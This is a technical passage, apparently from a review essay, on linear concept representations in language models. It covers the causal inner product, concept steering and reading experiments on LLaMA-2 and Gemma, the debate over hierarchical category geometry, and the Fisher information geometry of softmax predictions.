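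Two doubts remain about the theory. First, a 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so no inner product can be exactly causal if a language has more than 4,096 concepts that vary independently. Second, weighting all tokens equally when computing Σ is a choice. At λ = 0, every logit is zero and every token is equally likely, so Σ equals the output Fisher matrix H there. This fixed inner product therefore applies the geometry of a uniform prediction to every context.

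### The evidence from LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B, using 641 word pairs. Twenty-two of the concepts come from a standard set of analogies and are mostly grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense and noun⇒plural. Four are language pairs, and the last is frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs like "bad" and "terrible". The number of pairs per concept ranges from 4 (pronoun⇒possessive) to 63 (noun⇒plural), with 11 for male⇒female. Every word had to be a single token, but some tokens are ambiguous, which adds noise. For example, the French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary".

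For each concept, they averaged the pair differences to estimate γ̄_W. They then projected each difference onto the average of the others, so that it couldn't inflate its own score, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction substantially better than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats". This failure makes sense, because a seat is related to a bus quite differently from the way a page is related to a book. The differences for a concept share a common component but also contain a good deal of noise, so they don't meet the definition's requirement that they be parallel.

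Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Most of the exceptions were expected. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise alike while German capitalises all nouns.

The Euclidean inner product also did reasonably well in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues, but it made two kinds of error. Frequent⇒infrequent had high overlap with many concepts it should be separable from, and English⇒French had low overlap with French⇒German, although both involve French. The causal inner product corrected both. The difference was much larger in Gemma-2B, where the Euclidean inner product failed to capture meaning and the causal one still worked. Park and colleagues suggest this is because weight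 tying gives the origin a meaning in Gemma. A shared offset can't fully explain the failure, since concept directions are differences between vectors and any offset cancels. To explain it, tying would also have to stretch the vectors unevenly.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives some independent support. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few reusable features. The one in this paper produced features with no coherent meaning when it was trained on unembedding vectors that had not been rescaled by the covariance. The evidence is a set of example words, which readers have to judge by eye.

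To test whether a concept direction can be used to read a concept from a context vector, Park and colleagues took just over 200 contexts each from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated the two groups of context vectors, and the male⇒female direction did not, as the theory predicts.

To test steering, they asked ChatGPT-4 for sentence openings that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the", and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They then added αλ̄_W to the context vector, increasing α from 0 to 0.4. The gender direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation direction raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" and had almost no effect on those of "queen" over "king". The French⇒Spanish direction didn't change either much.

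These plots provide less evidence than their 15 contexts suggest. By the log-odds identity, the step changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by α(γ_queen − γ_king)·λ̄_W, which must be the same in every context. The experiment could still have failed if (γ_King − γ_king)·λ̄_W had been far from zero. But this number is the causal inner product of one capitalisation difference with the gender direction, so the experiment repeats the orthogonality test on particular words. Park and colleagues' check of the vocabulary assumption also repeats that test. They found that λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ were uncorrelated across all 32,000 tokens for separable concepts. Since λ̄_W = Σ⁻¹γ̄_W, the covariance of those two values is γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z, which is the causal inner product itself.

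The ranking of the whole vocabulary is more informative, because it depends on the context and on every other token. After "Long live the", the top token changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" from 0.2 onwards, and by 0.4 the top five also included "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen". So the step pushes towards female words in general. But "Queen" ranked above "queen" at 0.1 and below it at 0.2, whereas an exactly selective step would have kept their relative odds fixed. How far such shifts in logits show that steering has worked is a separate question.

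### Beyond single-word pairs

Many concepts that people want to steer have no word pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that word pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards.

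Nguyen and Leng start from pairs of prompts instead, one truthful and one untruthful, say, and take the difference dᵢ between the model's internal vectors for each pair. They map the differences into a space where concepts are supposed to have their proper geometry, using a matrix Ψ, and scale each to length one. They then assume that the results scatter around the true concept direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre is the sum of the scaled vectors. Mapped back, it points along

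Σᵢ dᵢ / ‖Ψdᵢ‖

Here Σᵢ is an ordinary sum over pairs. Nguyen and Leng tried two versions of Ψ: the identity, which gives Euclidean geometry, and the square root of the vocabulary covariance, which gives causal geometry.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, they estimated a truthfulness direction from six worked examples and used it to pick answers. Accuracy averaged 62.3% across three LLaMA-2 chat models, compared with 60.7% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the dominant direction in data. They also repeated the king and queen experiment at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, where their directions shifted the log-odds as intended.

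However, Nguyen and Leng's two geometries gave nearly the same directions, and so did a plain average of the differences. They attribute the match between the two geometries to LLaMA-2's unembedding matrix, which stretches most directions by similar amounts. They suggest that the plain average also matches because a transformer's internal vectors cluster in a narrow cone. A further reason for both matches may be that Ψ appears in the formula only in the weight that each example gets, so it can't rotate any of the differences. The method extends the idea of concept directions to longer text, but its success is little evidence for the causal inner product in particular.

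Languages are a harder test because they are related to one another. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, with word translations as counterfactual pairs. They tested all 28 pairwise contrasts among four Germanic and four Romance languages, plus three other concepts. Most contrasts had a usable direction, though it was weaker for close pairs such as Dutch and Swedish.

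Pairs of contrasts that shared no language were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions were between related languages. Marinov and colleagues warn that rescaling by the covariance in a high-dimensional space can produce near-right angles on its own. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The researchers therefore put more weight on the exceptions, because chance wouldn't make them match language families.

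There is a further reason for caution. By the 2024 definition, English⇒French and German⇒Spanish aren't separable at all, since a word can't be English or French and at the same time German or Spanish. The theory makes no prediction about their angle. Simple geometry does: if four points are all equally far apart, the line through any two is perpendicular to the line through the other two. Near-right angles between such contrasts thus mean that the languages are roughly equidistant, and related languages, being closer together, spoil the pattern in just the way Marinov and colleagues saw. (The shapes that whole families of languages form belong with the geometry of categories.)

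Reading was less selective than in the 2024 experiment. The Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French contexts from Spanish ones, although it involves neither language. Steering moved the log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

### Why training might produce straight directions

The definitions describe what a linear concept would look like but don't explain why a trained model should have any. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified picture of language. In this picture, each combination of values for a set of yes-or-no concepts determines a different token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, and the probability of each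 gender then depends only on the fixed concepts.

The first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of male to female in all of them, as it should if gender is independent of everything else. Then γ_queen − γ_king and γ_woman − γ_man have the same dot product with every such context vector, so the two differences are identical, and therefore parallel, within the space those context vectors span.

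Real concepts are rarely independent, and Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result for dependent ones. If gender depends directly on k other concepts, its differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. For k = 3, that allows up to eight dimensions rather than a single direction.

The second argument concerns contexts that settle the gender, such as "She is the". The correct probability of "king" there is zero, which softmax can approach but never reach. The ratio of the wrong token's probability to the right one's is exp(−Δ·λ), where λ is the context vector and Δ is the right token's unembedding vector minus the wrong one's, so training keeps increasing Δ·λ. This is the same problem as separating two classes of points with an exponential penalty for errors, where gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction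 depends only on the context vectors, so it is the same for king and queen as for man and woman, and the cosine between the two pairs' difference vectors approaches 1.

If the context vectors are trained at the same time, starting from mutually perpendicular vectors with suitably matched lengths, the differences between contexts also turn towards the same direction. Reading and steering directions then coincide in ordinary Euclidean geometry, and unrelated concepts are perpendicular. This would explain why the Euclidean inner product worked so well in LLaMA-2, even though the softmax formula gives no reason to prefer it. The proof covers one part of the training problem and lets the vectors grow without limit, whereas weight decay and the final normalisation limit their growth in a real model.

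The explanation may not depend on softmax itself. The first argument requires log-odds that are linear in λ, and among output layers that produce probabilities summing to one, only softmax has them for every pair of tokens. But the linearity of the log-ratios seems to matter more than the use of softmax. GloVe, a word-vector method from 2014, also produces analogies without softmax, by fitting dot products to the logarithms of how often words occur together. The second argument requires a penalty that shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. A separate yes-or-no prediction for each token, with σ in place of softmax, would provide one.

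Neither proof would apply to an output layer that lacked both properties. For instance, if probabilities were proportional to (γ_y·λ)², a token's probability would be exactly zero whenever its vector was perpendicular to λ, so training would not need to keep pushing it down. Whether such a model would still represent concepts as straight lines is an empirical question. Jiang and colleagues' simulations don't answer it, because they use softmax and cross-entropy.

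In that setting, the simulations fit the theory closely. With three to seven concepts linked at random, the token differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or higher with one another, and they matched the context differences about as well. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a more common optimiser, gave a similar pattern.

For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the average difference between translated sentences with the 27 token directions from the 2024 paper. The French–Spanish sentence difference aligned best with related language directions, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

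Given enough dimensions, the simulations also produced nearly perpendicular vectors for different concepts even when the concepts depended on one another. A right angle between two concepts in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that they can vary independently. This weakens the case for a fixed inner product, which relies on inferring independence from right angles.

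## Categories and hierarchies as shapes, and the random-word objection

Word pairs such as king and queen define the direction for gender, but most categories have no such pairs. For example, "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the causal inner product to concepts like "is an animal", and to hierarchies in which every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. In this account, a hierarchy appears as a set of right angles. Critics then found similar right angles among emotions, nonsense categories and random words, so the dispute is largely about which measurements could have given a different result.

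The argument takes place in rescaled coordinates. Park and colleagues replace each unembedding vector γ_y with

g_y = Σ^(−1/2)(γ_y − γ̄)

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector and Σ is the vocabulary covariance, as before. This step, known as whitening, gives the token vectors a variance of 1 in every direction. With a matching change to the context vectors, it turns the estimated causal inner product into the ordinary dot product.

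### Features as vectors with a length

A vector ℓ_animal represents the feature "is an animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely and, as before, does not affect concepts that can vary independently of the feature. Park and colleagues also require that adding it not change the odds between concepts inside the category, such as mammal and bird.

This requirement is strict. The choice between "cat" and "dog" lies inside the category, so adding ℓ_animal can't change their log-odds, which means that ℓ_animal·(g_dog − g_cat) = 0. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with ℓ_animal, and "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a single, lower value, and a shift of the origin sets that value to zero. The gap between the two values then gives the feature a natural length:

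ℓ_animal·g_y = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

Park and colleagues expect training to produce this only approximately, with the words scattered around each value by a small amount compared with the gap between the two values.

The four tokens below, with vectors chosen by hand, satisfy the condition for three nested features.

| Token | Vector | Dot product with ℓ_animal = (2, 0, 0) | With ℓ_mammal = (2, 2, 0) | With ℓ_dog = (2, 2, 4) |
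|---|---|---|---|---|
| fern | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| robin | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| dog | (2, 2, 4) | 4 | 8 | 24 |

Adding ℓ_animal to the context vector raises the logits of robin, cat and dog by 4 each and doesn't change fern's. The animals therefore become more likely, but their probabilities relative to one another stay the same.

Because the features have lengths, we can subtract them. The offset from animal to mammal is (0, 2, 0), and the offset from mammal to dog is (0, 0, 4). Each offset is perpendicular to its parent's vector, and the two offsets are perpendicular to each other. The vector for dog is therefore the sum of three mutually perpendicular parts, one each for animal, mammal and dog.

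Park and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever the feature vectors exist. The offset ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has a dot product of 4 with every mammal word in the example, −4 with every other animal word and 0 with everything else. It therefore represents the choice, among animals, between mammals and the rest. That choice lies inside the animal category, so adding ℓ_animal must not affect it, and under a causal inner product this makes the two vectors perpendicular:

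ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

It follows that ℓ_animal is also perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. By a similar argument, the contrast between plant and animal is perpendicular to the contrast between mammal and bird.

The protection applies only down the hierarchy, so a step meant to favour mammals over other animals can also change how likely it is that the model outputs an animal word. For example, adding the offset (0, 2, 0) lowers robin's logit by 4, raises those of cat and dog by 4, and leaves fern's unchanged.

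A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, becomes a polytope, the convex hull of its values' vectors. If the model can produce every possible distribution over the values, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird and fish cannot then lie on one line, because no step along it could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird. In a triangle, a step towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged.

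### Testing the vectors on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They treated each entry as a feature whose members were all the words below it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept entries with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

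Park and colleagues estimated each feature vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. It starts from the simplest estimate, the average of the members' vectors, but gives less weight to directions in which the members differ from one another, so that their dot products with the result are as equal as possible. The raw covariance of the members is unreliable because the vectors have 2,048 dimensions and a feature sometimes has only a few dozen words, so they used a version that pulls it towards a simpler matrix.

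For each concept, they estimated the vector ℓ from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each word's dot product with ℓ by ‖ℓ‖², so members should score 1 and other words 0. For most concepts, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. They then shuffled the vocabulary, so that "dog" might receive the vector of an unrelated word, and repeated the procedure. This time the held-out words scored close to 0. The noun concepts gave largely the same results in LLaMA-3-8B. The held-out test is the paper's strongest evidence, because it shows that the words in a category share a component that is also present in words that weren't used to estimate it.

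The cosines between feature vectors also followed the WordNet tree. Concepts with a common parent, such as mammal and bird, had more similar vectors than distant concepts did, and shuffling removed that similarity. Park and colleagues say their theory predicts this, since ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird both contain ℓ_animal. But in an exact representation, the remaining parts can cancel the shared one. There, ℓ_mammal has a zero dot product with every bird word, so it is perpendicular to any average of bird words. In the toy example, the vector for bird is (2, −2, 0), which is perpendicular to mammal's (2, 2, 0). The similarity between siblings is good evidence that the vocabulary reflects WordNet's structure, but it looks more like a departure from the exact theory than support for it.

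### The random-word objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, posted on LessWrong in 2024. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a list of emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated words. Joy words looked perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and simplices as the animals had. So did real animal words when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

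Their argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a feature vector is the average of its members, then

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a

Both ℓ_blegg·ℓ_lant and ‖ℓ_blegg‖² equal 1/3, so the offset ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is perpendicular to ℓ_blegg, as the theorem requires of a real hierarchy. (The post sums the three vectors, which would break this relation, but averaging them restores it.) The categories are meaningless, so the right angle can't be evidence that the model represents them.

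Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. The next step of the argument is that they will still be nearly perpendicular. As with the language contrasts, chance alone gives cosines of about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.022 for n = 2,048. The relations for bleggs and lants should therefore hold up to errors of about that size.

Whitening makes the covariance the identity matrix. The squared dot product between two token vectors, averaged over all pairs in the vocabulary, then equals n, and so does the average squared length. If the lengths are similar, the typical cosine must be about 1/√n in any model, trained or not, even if the vectors aren't random. Related words can still be far from perpendicular, but they make up a tiny share of all pairs.

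In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others, so almost any small set of categories will form a simplex.

### Which results the objection touches

The random-word objection applies most strongly to the pictures of animal categories, because Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to the same words they plotted. Whitened Gemma vectors have an average squared length of 2,048, so the average of 100 random ones has a squared length of about 20.5. Each of the 100 words also has a dot product of about 20.5 with that average, because the average contains one hundredth of the word's own vector. If scores are scaled so that members should get 1 and other words 0, the 100 words get roughly 1 ± 0.22 and the rest of the vocabulary gets roughly 0 ± 0.22. Even a meaningless category therefore separates cleanly from other words when it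 is tested on the words used to fit it. When tested on held-out words, the real vocabulary passed and the shuffled one failed.

The steering results have the same weakness. Park and colleagues added a parent contrast, normalised to length one, to the context vector. They then recorded how the log-odds changed for pairs of words that differ on the parent contrast and for pairs that differ on a child contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

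| Parent contrast added | Change for parent pairs | Child contrast | Change for child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The vectors behind the seemingly large parent changes also came from the full word lists, and with plain averages as the feature vectors, two groups of 100 random words each would give a change of about 6.4. The child changes average close to zero, as the theory requires, but the child pairs behaved much like random pairs. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so a step of length one in any direction changes the log-odds of two randomly chosen tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41. For an individual pair, a change of 1.2 still multiplies the odds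 by more than three.

The objection about joy and sadness is weaker. One of the WordNet study's authors replied under an earlier version of the post that the plot contained no estimate of a vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the critics' own word lists gave a cosine of 0.22, so the two were slightly similar. That is reasonable because the features "is about joy" and "is about sadness" are not opposites, since both become more likely in a text about feelings. Golechha and colleagues worry that such a geometry makes it impossible to steer both ways, but the contrast between the two emotions is the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness, which one can add to steer toward joy or subtract to steer toward sadness.

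High dimension alone also doesn't explain the right angle between a parent and its child's offset, ℓ_child − ℓ_parent. The theorem requires the dot product of ℓ_child and ℓ_parent to equal ‖ℓ_parent‖². If the two vectors were unrelated and perpendicular, the offset would point partly away from the parent, with a cosine of −0.71 for vectors of equal length. When Park and colleagues gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, the cosines were far from 0, while those for the true parents were close to 0.

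However, set membership alone can produce that overlap, even if we shuffle the vocabulary, as long as every "mammal" word stays on the "animal" list. If the parent has N words, each of squared length d, and the feature vectors are plain averages, then ℓ_child·ℓ_parent and ‖ℓ_parent‖² are both about d/N, so the offset is again perpendicular to the parent. This is the blegg example on a larger scale. In the experiment, the shuffled vectors produced the same near-zero cosines as the real ones. The critics are therefore correct that right angles estimated from complete word lists are not evidence of anything the model has learned.

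Park and colleagues conceded that their first experiments lacked adequate baselines, and the revised paper adds a test that draws 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that a child's sample no longer sits inside its parent's. The real vectors kept their cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. That shift is about what one would expect, since plain averages of shuffled vectors give −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 when it has three times as many. None of high dimension, whitening or set membership explains why the real vectors stayed near 0.

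It is less clear whether the hierarchy explains this. If all animal words share a component, as the held-out test indicates, then the average of a random half of them, treated as a "child" category, also contains that component. Subtracting ℓ_animal from this average leaves mostly noise, which is again nearly perpendicular to ℓ_animal. An arbitrary subset of animals would therefore pass the 70% test as well as mammals do. The result confirms that animal words have something in common, but it doesn't show that the model represents mammals as a part of animals.

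The right angles in Gemma also disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them. This result is equally consistent with their view that the causal inner product reveals the hierarchy and with the critics' view that whitening creates the right angles.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a later, different explanation for the pattern, deriving it from how often words appear near one another in text. For symmetric branches of WordNet, the theory predicts that the principal components of the word vectors (their main directions of variation) separate coarse categories first and finer ones later. The paper finds this both in word2vec, an older word-vector method, and in language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is "real and robust" but doesn't have to come from exactly perpendicular concept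 directions. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so on this account the informative part is the order in which they separate the categories.

### The lattice representation hypothesis

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, by Bo Xiong, describes hierarchy without right angles. Park and colleagues define a category by its members, whereas Xiong defines it by its attributes. A bird, for example, is something that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

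v·d_m ≥ τ_m

This condition cuts the space in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of bird shrinks the region to a sub-concept such as eagle. The smaller region lies inside the larger one whatever the angles between the attribute directions, so this account needs no particular inner product.

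The name comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A lattice is an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general common sub-concept, the meet, and a most specific common super-concept, the join. Xiong proves that thresholded directions produce such a lattice, but so does any table of yes-or-no attributes, even one filled in by coin flips. The test is therefore whether the directions recover the correct attributes and hierarchy.

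Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, taking the hierarchy from WordNet and using GPT-4o to propose the attributes and label every object. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The "mean" baseline uses simple averages instead of directions fitted to separate objects that have an attribute from those that lack it.

| Task | Domain | Fitted directions | Mean | Random |
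|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object have the attribute? | Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 |
| | Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 48.6 |
| Does one concept include the other? | Animals | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| | Events | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |

Gemma-7B gave similar results. The paper says the fitted directions always beat the baselines at recovering the hierarchy, but for plants in Mistral-7B they scored 57.1 and the mean scored 60.5.

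The join works fairly well in the paper's examples. For dog and wolf, the top results include "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meet is less convincing. For horse and zebra it returns "pony", "stallion" and "foal", and for eagle and falcon the results include "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither eagles nor falcons. These words are close to both inputs, but a meet should belong to both categories.

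The two accounts are also tested on somewhat different vectors. Xiong averages the model's last hidden states over the tokens of a name and over its synonyms, so names like "German shepherd" can be included, while Park and colleagues use the unembedding vectors of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) lists this restriction to single tokens as a limit of their method, since it rules out cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Xiong's results show that linear directions can recover much of a hierarchy from a model's vectors, but they neither establish nor rule out that the hierarchy takes the form of perpendicular offsets.

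### What a control would have to show

A right angle is evidence of hierarchy only if the same procedure does not produce one when the hierarchy is absent. Testing this requires made-up categories of the same sizes, nested in the same way and passed through the same whitening, with different words used for fitting and testing. The 70% test comes close, but it lacks a comparison with arbitrary subsets of real categories.

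A stricter test would estimate ℓ_animal from birds, fish and reptiles alone, estimate ℓ_mammal from mammal words, and measure the cosine between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. No word would contribute to both estimates, so shared words couldn't bring the cosine near 0. Shuffled vectors would give a cosine of about −0.71 for groups of equal size. A cosine near 0 would mean that mammals score as high along the animal direction as the animals used to estimate it. The offset would also have to separate held-out mammals from held-out birds, which the offset of an arbitrary group of animals could not do.

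## A geometry that changes with the prediction

The inner product used in the last two sections is the same whatever the model is about to predict. Park and colleagues (2026) start instead from the premise that the geometry of a model's vectors should reflect how the model uses them to produce behaviour. A transformer uses the context vector λ only to set the probabilities of the next token, so no other difference between two context vectors can matter. They therefore count context vectors as close when they give similar predictions.

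Information geometry treats probability distributions as points in a space and studies the distances and straight lines between them. C. R. Rao introduced its measure of distance, and Shun'ichi Amari developed much of the modern theory. The theory is simplest for exponential families, in which the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of the parameters minus a normalising term. The softmax layer is an exponential family with parameter λ when the unembedding vectors are held fixed. Volpi and Malagò (2019) built on Amari's work to make this identification for word vectors in *Natural Alpha Embeddings*.

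### Slope, curvature and KL divergence

The whole geometry comes from the log-normaliser, A(λ) = log Σ exp(γ_y·λ). Its gradient, which collects its slopes along every coordinate, is

∇A(λ) = Σ exp(γ_y·λ) γ_y / Σ exp(γ_y·λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ_y = φ(λ)

The mean unembedding φ is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example with father (−1, 1), mother (1, 1) and friend (0, 0), the mean unembedding at λ = (−2, 1) is (−0.92, 0.95). That is close to father's vector because father has 94% of the probability. At λ = (0, 1) it is (0, 0.84), halfway between father and mother and slightly towards friend. As long as the differences between the token vectors span the space, φ identifies a prediction just as well as λ does, so each prediction has two sets of coordinates.

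Differentiating once more gives the curvature of A. A small step δ in λ changes the probability of token y by P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ)·δ, so a token gains if its vector extends further than average in the direction of the step. Adding up the effect on φ gives

∇²A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ)(γ_y − φ)ᵀ = H(λ)

The output Fisher matrix H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability. A small step δ in λ changes φ by Hδ.

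The KL divergence between two predictions also depends only on A. Write λ₀ and λ for the two context vectors and put the softmax formula into the definition:

KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = Σ P(y | λ₀)[γ_y·λ₀ − A(λ₀) − γ_y·λ + A(λ)] = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀)

The right-hand side, and so the KL divergence, is the height at λ of the graph of A above the plane that touches the graph at λ₀. For a convex function, which never curves downwards, mathematicians call this height the Bregman divergence. *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) states the equality as a theorem for all exponential families and notes that the arguments swap order, so the KL divergence from P_λ₀ to P_λ is the Bregman divergence of λ from λ₀. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) derives the equality line by line.

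In the toy example, A is 3.066 at the starting point (−2, 1) and 1.862 at (0, 1). The first coordinate of φ at the starting point is −0.919 and the step is 2 units long, so the formula gives a divergence of 1.862 − 3.066 + 2 × 0.919 = 0.634. This matches the 0.63 nats calculated earlier from the token probabilities.

Squared Euclidean distance is a Bregman divergence too, the one that comes from the squared length of λ. Euclidean distance between context vectors would therefore be the right measure if A were a multiple of the squared length. Since it isn't, distances have to follow its actual curvature. For a small step δ, the height above the touching plane is approximately

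KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀH(λ)δ

so H acts as a ruler for small steps, and the ruler changes from one context to the next.

### How much the ruler varies

In the toy example, the upper-left entry of H is the variance of the tokens' first coordinates, which measure position along the father–mother axis. At λ = (−2, 1), the first coordinate is −1 with probability 0.936, 1 with probability 0.017 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.109. At λ = (0, 1), father and mother are equally likely and the variance is 0.845. Moving λ by 0.1 along this axis produces a KL divergence of about 0.0006 nats when starting from (−2, 1) and 0.0042 nats when starting from (0, 1).

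Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a formula that makes the reason easy to see. The squared length of a step under H is a sum over pairs of tokens:

δᵀHδ = Σ P(y)P(y′)[(γ_y − γ_y′)·δ]²

The term in square brackets is the change in the log-odds of y and y′, and only its weight, P(y)P(y′), depends on the context. The table shows the results for a one-unit step along the father–mother axis, including at the context vector λ = (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely.

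| Pair | Squared change in log-odds | Weight at (−2, 1) | Weight at (0, 1) | Weight at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father, mother | 4 | 0.016 | 0.178 | 0.111 |
| father, friend | 1 | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| mother, friend | 1 | 0.001 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Weighted total | | 0.109 | 0.845 | 0.667 |

At (−2, 1), "mother" is so unlikely that a change in its odds hardly affects the prediction. In a vocabulary of a quarter of a million tokens, nearly all pairs have negligible weight in any given context, so H depends almost entirely on the few tokens that could plausibly come next.

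The changing ruler also explains why KL divergence isn't symmetric. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for steps of any size, which adds up the local variance along the straight line from λ₀ to λ₁. With δ = λ₁ − λ₀,

KL(P_λ₁ ‖ P_λ₀) = ∫₀¹ τ δᵀH(λ₀ + τδ)δ dτ

The factor τ grows from 0 at λ₀ to 1 at λ₁, so the variance near λ₁ gets the most weight. This is why the two divergences between (−2, 1) and (0, 1) differ, at 0.63 and 1.20 nats. The larger one has (0, 1) as its first argument, and the variance there is nearly eight times as large as at (−2, 1). If H were the same everywhere, the two divergences would be equal.

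### Why this ruler and not another

Even if similar predictions should be close, there are several ways to measure how similar they are, such as the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has two interchangeable spellings of "father", and the model picks between them by tossing a coin. The spelling carries no information about the context, so splitting the token shouldn't change the distance between any two predictions. Nikolai Chentsov showed that, apart from an overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only smooth way of measuring small distances between distributions that meets every requirement of this kind. For softmax predictions, this metric is the ruler H. The Euclidean distance between probabilities fails because splitting a token with probability 0.9 into two with 0.45 each shrinks the token's contribution to the distance.

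Picozzi tests a consequence of the same theorem. If behaviour fixes the geometry of predictions but not that of internal vectors, the geometry of predictions should be more similar across models than the geometry of internal vectors. Picozzi gave the same passages to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including both recurrent networks and transformers. For each model, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between every pair of predictions and ranked the pairs by distance. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between internal vectors in the middle of the networks and 0.61 for those at the last layer.

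Good models of the same language must make somewhat similar predictions because they all approximate the same probabilities, and Picozzi proves a bound on how much they can differ. This supports the claim that predictions have a geometry that can be compared across models, unlike raw activation distances. It doesn't show that a concept such as gender has a particular shape in that geometry.

### Two kinds of straight line

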